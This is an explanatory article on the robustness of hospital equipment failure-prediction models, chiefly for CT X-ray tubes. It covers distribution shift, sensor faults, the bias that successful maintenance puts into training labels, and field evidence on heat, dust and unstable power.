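# Robustness of predictive models to environmental, usage and sensor variability in clinical practice

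## What hospital failure-prediction models do

A failure-prediction model estimates whether or when a machine, or one of its components, will fail. Hospitals use these models on expensive equipment that is hard to do without. A typical case is a computed tomography (CT) scanner, whose X-ray tube eventually wears out. When the tube fails, the hospital loses the scanner for two to three days on average, according to *Helping to maximize equipment uptime with predictive services*, a page from GE HealthCare, a manufacturer that sells such predictions. A few days' notice would let the hospital order a new tube and rearrange appointments. A model that gave good notice in its developers' tests may still predict poorly in service, because rooms get hotter, staff change how they scan, and sensors malfunction. Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving useful predictions despite such changes.

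### How a CT tube wears out

An X-ray tube is a sealed vacuum vessel that holds a tungsten filament facing a metal target, the anode. An electric current heats the filament until it releases electrons. A high voltage drives the electrons into the anode, where they produce X-rays. Less than 1% of the energy becomes useful X-rays, according to Spellman's *Common X-Ray Tube Failure Modes*, an engineering note from a maker of X-ray generators. The rest turns into heat, and in the rotating-anode tubes common in medicine, the spot where the electrons land can reach 2,800 °C.

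Heat damages the vacuum in several ways. *Anomaly prediction of CT equipment based on IoMT data* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how metal evaporates from the hot electrodes and coats the glass, tungsten particles enter the vacuum, and cracks in the glass let in air. Repeated heating and cooling also weaken the seals between glass and metal, and Spellman notes that the weakened seals can leak tiny amounts of gas.

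The vacuum in the tube acts as insulation. Gas, loose particles or a film of metal on the glass can let the high voltage arc across it. Arcing can leave streaks in the image and permanently damage the tube's insulation. It also etches the glass, which makes further arcs more likely. Wang and colleagues therefore treat arcing as an early sign that a tube is near the end of its life, but the sign is imperfect. Spellman says a tube that never arcs is extremely hard to make, and *Rare cause of tube arcing artifact* (Mithun et al., 2016) describes a scanner that produced the typical image fault for a reason not found in the earlier literature.

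Models rely on indirect readings because nobody can look inside a working tube. The temperature of the cooling oil is a rough guide to the tube's own temperature. Anode voltage matters because a higher voltage can bridge a weakened vacuum more easily. Scan time shows how long the tube has been working, and long runs at full power make arcing more likely. In two of the three best models that Wang and colleagues built, the most informative inputs were the highest oil temperature and the highest anode voltage of the preceding few days. In the third, a sudden change in tube current ranked first and oil temperature second.

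### Corrective, preventive and predictive maintenance

Corrective maintenance means repairing a machine once it has broken down or is in poor condition. Preventive maintenance means servicing it at fixed intervals, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance means monitoring it continuously and servicing it when the data suggest it will fail. *Predictive Maintenance for Medical Imaging Equipment*, from Canada's health technology agency (CADTH), gives these definitions and describes the preventive approach as the most common in health care. Fixed schedules miss many problems. Canadian CT and MRI units averaged about 50 hours of unplanned downtime a year in 2019–2020. Fixed schedules can also waste money, because technicians following them replace some parts too early (*Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, 2023).

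*Two Different Maintenance Strategies in the Hospital Environment* (Sezdi, 2016) uses the term "predictive maintenance" differently. The programme it describes covered 134 high-technology devices at a Turkish university hospital and consisted of manufacturers' service schedules and daily checks by users. It used no predictive model, so under the definitions above it was preventive.

### From log file to work order

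Most large scanners already contain the sensors that a model needs, and store their readings in log files. The first task is to turn these irregular records into a regular table. Wang and colleagues averaged each sensor's readings by day. They then moved a window of a few days along the record and calculated features (summary values for the model), such as the highest oil temperature in the window or whether the current had jumped by more than a set amount. In *Smart Sensor Network Architecture with Machine Learning-Based Predictive Monitoring*, Pajaziti and Statovci (2026) worked mainly from event messages instead. They grouped 272,948 log events from one scanner in Kosovo into 13,468 ten-minute windows and described each with 76 features, including counts of severe events and measures of sudden bursts of activity.

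Training also requires labels, which mark the past periods that the model should learn to recognise. A Siemens patent application describes grouping daily event logs by a chosen prediction interval and labelling a group as positive if it contains a known failure. An algorithm then fits a model that separates the positive groups from the rest. Once in service, the model receives new data in the same format and produces a score, and the software raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

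A person normally decides how to respond to an alert. CADTH describes technicians receiving alerts and inspecting the equipment by hand before choosing a course of action. *Predictive Maintenance Tool for Non-Intrusive Inspection Systems* (2021) describes a similar process for the high-energy X-ray systems that customs officers use at border crossings. Specialists at a monitoring centre see each alert beside the log events that produced it. If they accept the alert, they deal with the fault themselves or escalate it. In a hospital, the equivalent step ends in a work order to inspect, repair or replace a part.

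### Three kinds of output

Some models assign a failure class. A common variant gives the probability of failure within a set period, such as the next week. In *Classifying X-Ray Tube Malfunctions* (2025), a team at the Technical University of Košice trained models to classify CT tubes as working or faulty. Each classification used 20,190 consecutive measurements of 55 quantities, or about 69 days of scanning. The meaning of a class depends on how the training data were labelled. The Košice team had no record of when or why each tube broke down, so it counted a tube as faulty if the hospital later replaced it. These labels can mislead the model, because technicians sometimes replace a tube early when they are already on site, or replace one damaged by something outside it. The team expected few such cases.

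Other models produce an anomaly score, which measures how far a machine's behaviour departs from normal. *A Fault Detection Method Based on an Oil Temperature Forecasting Model* applies this approach to a helicopter gearbox, using a model trained on healthy operation to predict the oil temperature from load, speed, ambient temperature and other readings. The score is the difference between the actual and predicted temperatures, and a difference above a threshold suggests that the gearbox has deteriorated. This approach needs few or no examples of failure, which is an advantage where failures are rare, but the unusual behaviour it detects may be harmless. Pajaziti and Statovci, for instance, had no confirmed failures to learn from and labelled windows of log data as anomalous by applying statistical rules to the same logs. A high score from their models therefore indicates unusual log activity,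 which may or may not precede a breakdown.

The third output is remaining useful life, the time a component has left before it fails. *Dual-Branch Deep Learning with Dynamic Stage Detection for CT Tube Life Prediction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicts it in days for CT tubes, up to a maximum of 30. The model outputs 30 for any tube it classifies as stable and starts counting down only when it detects deterioration. A number of days is easy to plan around, but a large error, such as predicting 20 days for a tube with 5 left, could leave the hospital without a scanner. Such predictions are also slow to check. As *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* notes, nobody knows a component's true remaining life until it reaches its end, and a hospital that replaces a tube early because of a prediction never finds out how long the tube would have lasted.

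### Measuring performance

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is the most familiar measure but often the least helpful. Suppose a hospital monitors its scanners for 1,000 scanner-days, of which 10 fall just before a failure. A model that raises an alarm on 8 of those 10 days and on 50 of the 990 ordinary ones has an accuracy of 94.8%. A model that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99%, even though it would miss every failure.

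Precision and recall bring the difference out. They use the numbers of true positives (*TP*, correct alarms), false positives (*FP*, false alarms) and false negatives (*FN*, missed failures):

- precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*), the share of alarms that are right;
- recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*), the share of failures that raise an alarm.

In the example, recall is 80%, but precision is only 14% (8 of 58 alarms), so technicians would make about six wasted inspections for each useful one. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. The right balance depends on the cost of an inspection compared with that of a breakdown.

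A model can have high accuracy and still miss most failures. One model that Wang and colleagues tested had 94% accuracy but only 12% recall, so it missed nearly nine in ten of the periods it was meant to catch. Their raw data contained 33 observations with arcing and 733 without, so always predicting "no arcing" would have been right for about 96% of the observations. The figure for their tests differs because they extended each arcing label over several days. They preferred a model with 79% accuracy and 77% recall.

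Precision also depends on how common failure is among the machines tested. The Košice data contained almost equal numbers of working and faulty tubes. Over five rounds of testing, the best model was correct in all 60 predictions for tubes that hospitals later replaced, but wrongly flagged working tubes in 17 of 70 predictions, giving a precision of 78%. If only one tube in a hundred were close to failure, the same error rates would produce about 240 false alarms for every 10 correct ones, a precision of 4%.

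AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it. Guessing gives a value of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing models because it needs no threshold, but it does not reflect how rare the event is. Wang and colleagues' preferred model had an AUROC of 0.88 but a precision of 45%, so more than half of its alarms were false.

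Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives a 20% risk of failure on each of 100 days, failure should follow about 20 of those days. A model can rank days correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated, since doubling every small risk would leave the order unchanged. Calibration matters to a hospital that weighs the cost of a new tube against the risk of waiting, yet none of the three CT classification studies described here reports it. Wang and colleagues repeated the rare arcing cases in their training data to balance the classes. This common technique can help a model detect rare events, but it tends to inflate predicted risks unless someone corrects them afterwards.

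### Three sources of change

All of these measures show how a model performs on the data its developers had. Three kinds of change can make the data different once the model is in use.

The first is the operating environment, meaning the physical and technical surroundings of a device. Manufacturers typically specify a maximum room temperature of 25 or 30 °C. According to Spellman, a tube's housing can run about 50 degrees hotter than the room under heavy load. A hotter room or dust on the heat exchanger may make the oil ten degrees warmer even though the vacuum is sound. The extra heat is bad for the tube in the long run, but a model that has learned to associate hot oil with imminent arcing may raise the alarm far too soon. The gearbox researchers guarded against this kind of error by including ambient temperature as an input. The Košice team, by contrast, removed the date and time of each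 scan because they assumed that environmental conditions were constant.

Usage patterns (how often, how hard and in what way staff operate a device) change how fast it wears. In Spellman's example, an operator lowers the voltage of a rotating-anode tube from 125 to 50 kilovolts and keeps the current at 300 milliamperes. The filament then needs 16% more power. Its temperature rises by only 3.8%, but tungsten evaporates about three times as fast and the filament lasts a third as long. *Maintenance Optimization for Asset Networks with Unknown Degradation Parameters* (2024) notes that filaments in the X-ray systems that guide surgical procedures degrade only during exposures, and only when the current is high enough. Two tubes with the same age and the same number of scans can therefore be in very different condition. Leaving a tube idle can also cause problems, because gas builds up inside it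 and can cause arcing when staff switch it on again.

The third source is the sensors. Noise is random error in a reading, an offset is a constant error, and drift is an error that grows over time. A thermocouple, a common temperature sensor, needs good thermal contact with the surface it measures. If it works loose, it will usually read too low, and a model that depends on it may miss an overheating tube. Faults further along the data path can cause similar errors. Wang and colleagues counted a tube as idle if their system received no data from it for a day, but they also report gaps in the record caused by faults in that system, so a network failure and an idle scanner would look the same in the model's data.

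Patient-deterioration models estimate a patient's risk of an event such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) or organ failure, usually from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the health record. They alert a nurse or doctor instead of a technician, but are subject to the same three kinds of change: a new laboratory system alters their technical environment, a change in how often staff order blood tests alters their inputs, and a faulty monitor gives them wrong readings, much as a loose thermocouple does to a tube model. They are a useful comparison because hospitals have used them more widely and researchers have studied them in use for longer. The comparison is limited because a tube does not recover with treatment and a hospital has far fewer scanners than patients.

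## Why changed conditions make a model wrong

A failure-prediction model learns regularities from past data, and its predictions are sound only while those regularities last. Let *x* be the model's inputs, such as oil temperature and scan time, and let *y* be 1 if the machine fails within the prediction period and 0 if it does not. The joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome. Distribution shift means that this distribution in use differs from the one in the training data. A busier scanning list, a tube from a new supplier and a faulty thermocouple can all cause a shift, but they alter different parts of the distribution and damage predictions in different ways.

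### Types of shift

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*) × *P*(*x* | *y*)

*P*(*x*) is how often each set of readings occurs, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is the risk of failure for a given set of readings. *P*(*y*) is the overall frequency of failure, and *P*(*x* | *y*) is how often each set of readings occurs before a failure and at other times. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic types of shift by which of these factors changes.

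Covariate shift is a change in *P*(*x*) while *P*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. If a hospital adds an evening clinic, its CT scanner spends more of the day at high power. The oil is hot more often, but the risk at any given oil temperature is unchanged. A model that learned the true risk at every temperature would still be right. In practice, a model is reliable only where it had plenty of training data, and one with few training days above 60 °C has to extrapolate there.

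Label shift is a change in *P*(*y*) while *P*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. It can happen when a hospital replaces several old tubes at once. Fewer tubes are then close to failure, but these show the same signs as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of failure at every reading fall in the same proportion as the overall odds. If the share of days followed by a failure drops from 4.3% to 1%, readings that used to mean a 20% risk now mean about 5%. A model that still predicts 20% ranks the tubes as well as before but is badly calibrated.

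Concept shift is a change in *P*(*y* | *x*) while *P*(*x*) stays the same. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (Miller and Dubrawski, 2020) gives the example of a new supplier whose replacement parts have slightly different tolerances. If the seals of the new tubes withstand less heat, an oil temperature that used to be safe becomes a warning sign. This kind of shift is hard to notice because the inputs look normal and the errors appear only when tubes fail.

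Butler and colleagues add a fourth type, in which *P*(*y*) stays the same and *P*(*x* | *y*) changes. For example, if a replacement thermocouple reads five degrees too high, tubes fail as often as before, but the readings that precede a failure are different.

Terminology varies between fields, and real changes often fit more than one type. *Continual learning for predictive maintenance* (Hurtado, Salvati and colleagues, 2023) lists a new definition of a fault as an example of a change in *P*(*y*). But if a hospital began to count a tube's first arc, rather than its final breakdown, as a failure, the risk of failure for the same readings would change too. Butler and colleagues consider such joint shifts more common than not in healthcare.

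Shifts can arise between places as well as over time. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes institutional shift, which occurs when a model is used at a new hospital, from operational shift, which occurs when conditions change within one hospital. The paper is about models for patients, but the distinction applies equally to scanners. Hurtado and colleagues warn of a related problem, sample selection bias, which occurs when most training data come from machines in one place with its own temperature and humidity. The CT data that Wang and colleagues used could have this bias. Most of the arcing cases came from one of three scanners and fell within a few months, so a model could learn to treat the conditions of that scanner in that period as signs of arcing.

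The timing of a shift affects how easy it is to recognise. A new sensor changes the data overnight, dust builds up gradually, and summer heat returns every year. A model trained from October to March may fail in July and appear to recover in autumn. Equipment ageing also changes the data, even if the room, the workload and the sensors stay the same. In their study of CT tube life, Chen and colleagues report that the data differ significantly between a tube's early period, middle period and approach to failure. A model trained mainly on new tubes would therefore receive unfamiliar data as the tubes aged.

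Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, start from the premise that only some shifts make a model worse and that the outcomes needed to identify those shifts are often missing. A hospital may therefore know that its scanner data have changed without knowing whether to distrust the predictions.

### One statistical change, several causes

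A hospital may know which part of the distribution has changed but not how to correct for it. Butler and colleagues describe an imaginary sepsis model that works well at the hospital that developed it and poorly at another. The inputs are distributed differently at the second hospital, so investigators try importance weighting, which gives more weight to the training cases that resemble the new data. Performance barely improves. The investigators then notice that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which would give different readings for the same patient. Importance weighting assumes that a given reading carries the same risk at both hospitals. That assumption is false here, so the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

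With CT scanners, too, different causes can produce the same change in the data. Suppose the average oil-temperature reading of a CT tube rises by five degrees. A chart of the readings might look the same whether the cause is a heavier workload, failed air conditioning or a sensor offset. If the workload is heavier, the oil really is hotter and the tube is under more strain. The old link between temperature and risk may still hold, and retraining with more weight on hot days could help. If the air conditioning has failed, the oil is also hotter, but a model with room temperature among its inputs could allow for this. If the sensor has gained an offset, the tube hasn't changed, and a technician should recalibrate the sensor or subtract five degrees from its readings.

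Butler and colleagues propose separating such cases with a causal graph, in which each variable is a point and arrows run from each cause to its direct effects. For a CT tube, arrows might run from workload and room temperature to oil temperature, and from oil temperature to the sensor reading. A square marks the source of the shift, with an arrow to each variable it alters directly. If the source is a faulty sensor, the square's only arrow goes to the reading, whereas if it is a failed air conditioner, an arrow goes to room temperature. Drawing the graph requires knowledge of the equipment beyond what is in the data, but the graph shows which relationships should still hold after the change.

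How a change affects a model depends partly on whether an input is a cause or a symptom of wear. Scan time is a cause, while arcs and error messages in the log are symptoms. Hidden wear causes both these symptoms and the later breakdown, so the symptoms can help predict it. If failures become rarer but nothing else changes, the symptoms still relate to wear in the same way, and the model needs only an adjustment for the new failure rate. But if a software update changes how the scanner logs arcs, the old relationship between arc counts and wear no longer holds, and the model should stop using arc counts until new data are available.

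Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs have limits. People often draw them wrongly or leave something out, and some influences on a hospital's data, such as professional habits, are hard to describe formally. When a shift is weak, a graph may not be worth the effort, because many different models would still perform well. An input whose relationship with failure varies between sites can still be useful, although nobody can confirm in advance that it will help.

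For models that predict patient deterioration, it matters whether the patients or the measurement practices have changed. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) concludes that models may carry over to new patient populations but not to new measurement practices, and recommends that external validation consider both. A model could perform differently at two hospitals with similar patients if one takes blood samples twice as often.

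### Noise and offset in a sensor

Sensor faults are the easiest of these changes to describe mathematically. Adams, DeCollo and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*, write a faulty reading as

*s*′ = *s* + *b* + *e*

where *s* is the normal reading, including the sensor's ordinary measurement error, and *b* is a constant offset. The last term, *e*, is extra random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ (tau). Writing E for the expected value and Var for the variance, the mean of the faulty readings is

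E[*s*′] = E[*s*] + *b* + E[*e*] = E[*s*] + *b*

The noise drops out because its positive and negative errors cancel on average. The variance is

Var(*s*′) = Var(*s*) + Var(*e*) + 2 Cov(*s*, *e*) = Var(*s*) + τ²

A constant offset shifts the mean but not the variance, because it moves every reading by the same amount and leaves their distances from the mean unchanged. If the noise is independent of the signal, their covariance, which measures whether two quantities vary together, is zero. The noise then raises the variance but does not change the expected mean.

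A fault's effect therefore depends on how the model summarises the readings. A model that uses only averages should tolerate noise, and one that uses only variances should tolerate offsets. Adams and colleagues also found this pattern in experiments on hydraulic data. Averaging does not remove all the noise, because the errors in a finite sample do not cancel exactly. If each error has a standard deviation of τ, the average of *n* independent errors has a standard deviation of τ/√*n*, so averaging 100 readings removes 90% of the noise, but averaging four removes only half.

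Noise does shift some other summaries, such as a maximum, because the highest of several values tends to be one with a large positive error. The preferred model of Wang and colleagues uses a maximum, the highest daily average oil temperature over five days. For five independent, normally distributed values, the expected maximum is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If noise makes the spread 1.5 times as large, the expected maximum rises to 1.74 of the original standard deviations above the mean, much as it would if the sensor had an offset. Wang and colleagues averaged each day's readings first, which removes much of this effect if the errors are independent from one reading to the next.

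The same model also uses day-to-day changes. Subtracting one day's value from the next cancels a constant offset but not random errors, so the difference has twice the noise variance of a single value. Some inputs share a sensor. Wang and colleagues had no direct measurement of tube current, so they calculated it by dividing energy use by voltage and scan time. A voltage reading 5% too high would make the calculated current about 5% too low, distorting two inputs in opposite directions.

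The formula does not fit every fault. The error of a loose thermocouple grows as the surface it measures heats up, so the error is not independent of the signal and the covariance term is no longer zero. If the thermocouple registers only 80% of the difference between the surface and a constant room temperature, the average measured difference falls by 20% and the variance by 36%. Drift is another variation, which Adams and colleagues represent as a straight line added to the readings. Over a few days a slow drift is almost indistinguishable from a constant offset, but over a year it also raises the variance, because early and late readings contain different errors.

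All of these errors make a model less accurate when they differ between training and use. If a sensor read five degrees too high throughout training, the model has already adjusted to the error. If a technician later corrects the sensor, readings for the same temperature will be five degrees lower than they were in the training data.

### What a sensor error does to an alarm

A simple alarm shows the size of these effects. Suppose a healthy machine's readings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma), and the software raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3σ above their mean. A fault raises the readings by 4σ on average.

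| State of the sensor | Healthy readings that raise an alarm | Faulty readings that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.13% | 84% |
| Offset of +1σ | 2.3% | 98% |
| Offset of −1σ | 0.003% | 50% |
| Noise that makes the total spread 1.5σ | 2.3% | 75% |

With an offset of +1σ, a healthy reading needs to be only 2σ above its usual level, instead of 3σ, to trigger the alarm. Extra noise with a standard deviation of only about 1.1σ produces the same false-alarm rate, because it raises the total standard deviation to 1.5σ, which puts the 3σ threshold two standard deviations away. In either case, a machine with one independent reading a day gives a false alarm about every six weeks instead of every two years.

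A negative offset is more dangerous because the system raises fewer alarms. The average faulty reading now lies exactly on the threshold, so half of the faulty readings go undetected. Staff have no false alarms to complain about, so the problem may stay hidden until a machine breaks down.

The errors also differ in how easily a hospital can undo them. The hospital can correct a constant offset by moving the threshold by the same amount, which restores the original performance. This doesn't work for noise, because noise destroys information. To bring false alarms back to 0.13%, the hospital would have to raise the threshold to 4.5σ, and the alarm would then detect only 37% of faulty readings. A constant offset leaves AUROC at 0.998, while the noise lowers it to 0.970. However, an offset leaves AUROC unchanged only for a single machine or for a fleet whose sensors all have the same offset.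 If only one scanner in ten reads too high, its healthy readings will rank above those of other scanners in worse condition.

### When failures become rarer

A model can also become less useful although its sensors are accurate and it recognises failures as well as ever. Wang and colleagues' preferred model had a recall of 77%, and its published results imply a false-positive rate of about 21%, meaning that it raised an alarm in about a fifth of the cases without arcing. Arcing appeared in 4.3% of the hospital's original observations. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-positive rate and π the frequency of the event, then

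precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

If 4.3% of 1,000 cases were events, the model would catch 33 of the 43 events and raise 201 false alarms, a precision of about 14%. If only 1% were events, it would catch about 8 of 10 and raise 208 false alarms, a precision of 3.6%. Technicians would then make 27 wasted inspections for each useful one, up from six, even though recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC stayed the same.

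The 45% precision that Wang and colleagues reported is higher because their extended arcing labels made about 18% of the test cases positive, a share inferred from their results. The comparison is rough because error rates for these extended periods may not hold for single days.

### Prevented failures leave no label

Good maintenance is one reason failures become rarer, and it also makes a model harder to judge. GE HealthCare describes a large US hospital that uses the company's Tube Watch service to replace CT tubes before they are due to fail. If a tube is replaced in time, the failure never happens and never enters the records. The labelling rule in the Siemens patent application treats only periods with a known failure as positive, so the days before the replacement would count as an example of normal operation despite their warning signs.

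In the example of 1,000 cases, the model raised 33 correct alarms and 201 false ones, and missed 10 failures. Suppose technicians act on half of the alarms and prevent 17 failures. The records then contain 26 failures, 16 of which followed an alarm. Recall appears to have fallen from 77% to 62%, and precision from 14% to 7%, although the model is as good as before. If technicians acted on every alarm and prevented all 33 failures, every alarm would appear false. Retraining on these records would make the model worse, because it would learn that the clearest warning signs are harmless.

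The Košice team's rule counts every replaced tube as faulty, which causes the opposite problem. It correctly labels tubes that would have failed without replacement, but it also counts tubes that didn't need replacing as faulty. If a hospital replaced a tube after each of the 234 alarms, every alarm would count as correct, including the 201 false ones.

Leaving out the machines that received maintenance does not solve the problem. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) explain that this replaces one bias with another. People usually intervene where they think the risk is highest, so the remaining machines are an unrepresentative, low-risk group. Chen and colleagues also show that mixing treated and untreated cases can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. A model that gives its highest scores to the cases that intervention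 helps most will tend to look worse than it is, because the predicted event does not happen in those cases.

Their solution is to assign the intervention at random and judge the model mainly by what happens in untreated cases. They also reweight the data from treated cases so that these can contribute. They mention infrastructure maintenance as one field with this problem, but a randomized trial would be hard to arrange for CT tubes. A hospital would have to ignore some alerts deliberately, and with only a few scanners it would learn little from each breakdown it allowed.

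*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes the same problem with EuroSCORE2, a cardiac risk score. A new score fitted to today's patients would estimate their risk after doctors had seen the old score and perhaps acted on it. The paper adds that recording those actions directly is often impractical in UK healthcare. Maintenance departments can record their actions more easily, because replacing a tube normally produces a work order, although the order may not show whether the tube was about to fail.

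When a tube is replaced before it fails, its record shows only that it lasted at least until then. Statisticians call such a record censored. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) notes that most maintenance datasets are heavily censored, and that treating censored records as failures, or discarding them, biases the estimates. Survival analysis can use censored records correctly, but its standard methods assume that the reason observation stopped is unrelated to the remaining risk of failure. Replacing a tube because a model predicted its failure violates that assumption.

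### Repairs change the data that follow

Maintenance also changes the machine itself. Miller and Dubrawski illustrate the consequences with three machines. The first wears out and fails without repair, so the time to failure is known for every earlier reading. The second is repaired halfway through its life and fails much later. Its early readings look like those of a machine with a long life left, but the repair provided the extra time. The third never fails during the study, so a simple model of remaining useful life cannot use its data.

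Many models assume that maintenance makes a machine as good as new. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) points out that the effects researchers have studied range from complete renewal to maintenance that causes a failure. A new CT tube, for instance, leaves a dusty heat exchanger as dusty as before. Replacing a part can also disrupt the data. Wang and colleagues calculated daily scan time from the increase in a running total. If that total restarted at zero with a new tube, the first day's scan time would be a large negative number unless someone corrected it.

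*Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (Cody, Adams and Beling, 2021) provides the clearest measurement of this effect, using a hydraulic actuator, a device that turns fluid pressure into movement. A model distinguished healthy from damaged states with 98% accuracy, but after technicians took the actuator apart and rebuilt it, the same model did only slightly better than guessing. According to the paper, small differences in fastener tightness or sensor position can be enough to degrade predictions. Transfer learning, which adapts what a model has learned on one machine for use on another, brought accuracy back to almost 90%.

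To find out what had changed, the team simulated the same faults before and after the rebuild and compared the sensor data. They measured the distance between the distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The actuator's data changed little for healthy operation, with a distance of 0.22, but much more for damaged operation, with a distance of 0.54.

This result is awkward for anyone monitoring a model in service, because nearly all the data come from healthy machines. Cody and colleagues calculated an overall distance of 0.41 when damaged states made up 60% of the data, but only 0.22 when they made up 1%, the same as for healthy data alone. A drift detector that compared only the incoming readings would therefore register a modest change, even though the model had lost most of its ability to recognise a failure. The experiment involved one rebuild of one actuator on a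 test stand, which differs from replacing a sealed X-ray tube. But a hospital running the same check on a CT scanner would need data from failing tubes both before and after the repair, and successful maintenance leaves very few failing tubes to collect data from.

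## What hospital records show about environment, use and sensors

Repair records, staff surveys and field tests show which conditions around hospital equipment vary and which cause harm. Gupta, Madaan and Lathwal (2026), in *Factors Affecting the Functioning of Critical Medical Equipment*, studied 250 devices at a teaching hospital in New Delhi, including cardiac monitors, infusion pumps, ventilators and defibrillators. They reviewed ward logbooks, service slips and complaint registers from April 2014 to March 2016. For another six months, an investigator visited the wards every week, noted each breakdown and asked nurses, technicians and service engineers what had caused it.

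Devices were out of order for an average of 8.78% of their service time (the downtime index), above the 5% allowed by the hospital's purchasing terms. The paper's abstract attributes 25.28% of downtime to inadequate maintenance, 14.94% to product failure and 14.18% to mishandling. But its detailed breakdown implies about 24% for product failure, 23% for inadequate maintenance, 15% for administrative delays and 13% for mishandling. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the order of the causes is uncertain.

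Environmental stress accounts for less than 0.1% of downtime in the breakdown. This figure probably understates its effect, because when heat or bad power destroys a part, staff may record it as a product failure. Gupta and colleagues describe sensor leads that stuck together in high temperatures after staff had folded them, which they treat as a storage problem.

The logbooks also seem to have missed many breakdowns. During the six months of weekly visits, devices were out of order about 24% of the time. If the 8.78% average covers all 30 months, as one passage of the paper states, the earlier logbooks imply only about 5%. The equipment may have deteriorated, but Gupta and colleagues suspect poor record-keeping. Some wards replaced a broken device with a spare from a nearby store and never reported the fault. A model trained on such logbooks would treat many breakdowns as normal operation.

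Another reason downtime is a poor training label is that it includes the wait for a repair. Cardiac monitors were out of order 41.8% of the time, but the figure ranged from 6% to 80% between manufacturers. The monitor with 80% downtime had failed under warranty, before the hospital could negotiate a maintenance contract. A model trained to predict downtime would partly predict contract problems.

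Studies like this one can show what harms equipment. They do not run a prediction model alongside the records, so they do not measure how much accuracy a model loses when conditions change.

### Heat, humidity, dust and unstable power

Oxygen concentrators, which extract oxygen from room air for patients, are especially exposed to their surroundings. A compressor pushes the air through sieve beds, which contain zeolite, a mineral that traps nitrogen. Dust clogs the inlet filter, so the compressor works harder, and a hot room makes it harder to cool. Zeolite also takes up water, and damp zeolite traps less nitrogen, so the machine's output contains less oxygen.

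*Design and maintenance of medical oxygen concentrators in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Ibrahim, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 studies of oxygen supply. In a Gambian study, most repairs cost less than $10, but failures of compressors, sieve beds and circuit boards took more time and money. The review also mentions a concentrator in Benin that ran beyond its manufacturer's limits with filters nobody had ever changed.

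Climate only partly explains why oxygen concentrators fail. *Providing oxygen to children in hospitals*, a review of oxygen projects, links early failures to concentrators that nobody had tested for hot and humid conditions and to projects that used a mix of concentrator models. In a comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, 28 of 36 concentrators in Malawi were working after four years, compared with 13 of 25 after three years in Mongolia, which is much colder. Performance varied by brand, and both countries had limited resources for maintenance.

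Unstable power damages the electronics in medical equipment. Voltage can sag or surge briefly, spike for microseconds or fail altogether. For *Poor power quality is a major barrier to providing optimal care*, Messersmith, Ladha and colleagues (2022) interviewed 66 people about newborn units in central India. A maintenance contractor described a room where about 50 instruments were connected directly to the mains. The circuit tripped, circuit boards failed and radiant warmers, which heat newborn babies from above, burned out. Staff often switched warmers off at the device but not at the wall, which left the electronics exposed to surges even when the warmers were not in use.

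Ward staff generally did not consider the power supply a problem, but contractors and manufacturers did. Manufacturers have an interest in blaming the supply, and Messersmith and colleagues did not measure the voltage. But if the contractors are right, nurses' logs would rarely mention the power supply as the cause of a failure. One paediatrician thought that a sudden shutdown could cause faults up to eight months later. A model that used only the last few days of data would miss such a delayed effect.

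Measurements elsewhere confirm that the power supply can be very unstable. *Oxygen Inequity in the COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* reports that eleven health facilities in rural Kenya had a median of seven power cuts a week, with a median length of 17 minutes. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a 75-day trial at a Ugandan hospital that recorded 1,284 cuts, or about 17 a day, with an average length of about three minutes. Cuts this short would barely change a sensor's daily average reading, although each one stops and restarts the equipment.

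The link from unstable power to damage is less well documented. *Solar powered oxygen systems in remote health centers in Papua New Guinea* (Duke, Hwaihwanje and colleagues, 2017) reports that recorders at five district hospitals detected frequent outages, fluctuations and surges. Duke and colleagues consider these very likely to damage concentrators, but did not trace individual failures to them. *Implementation and 8-year follow-up of an uninterrupted oxygen supply system* reports that most concentrators were still in service after eight years at a Gambian hospital with an uninterruptible power supply, which uses a battery to keep the voltage steady. The hospital's technicians also maintained the concentrators regularly, so the steady voltage may be only part of the reason they lasted. Some failure-prediction models for scanners use power quality as an input.

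### Testing devices under harsh conditions

Laboratory exposure tests can isolate one condition at a time. Asma, Heenan and colleagues (2023) used them in *Avoid equipment graveyards* to choose newborn-care devices for hospitals with few resources, where ward temperatures often exceeded 40 °C.

| Condition | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Heat | 50 °C and relative humidity below 50% for 16 hours |
| Humidity | 95% relative humidity for 48 hours, alternating between 25 and 40 °C every 12 hours |
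| Dust | 400 g/m² of circulating dust, with particles smaller than 75 micrometres, for 4 hours |
| Power | Changes of ±8% and ±12% in a 220-volt supply, then complete power failure |

The dust test represented more than 18 months without cleaning in a Malawian hospital. The team excluded small portable devices that staff clean often. One unit of each product stayed switched on during the exposures. After each exposure, a tester returned the unit to normal conditions and repeated the performance checks.

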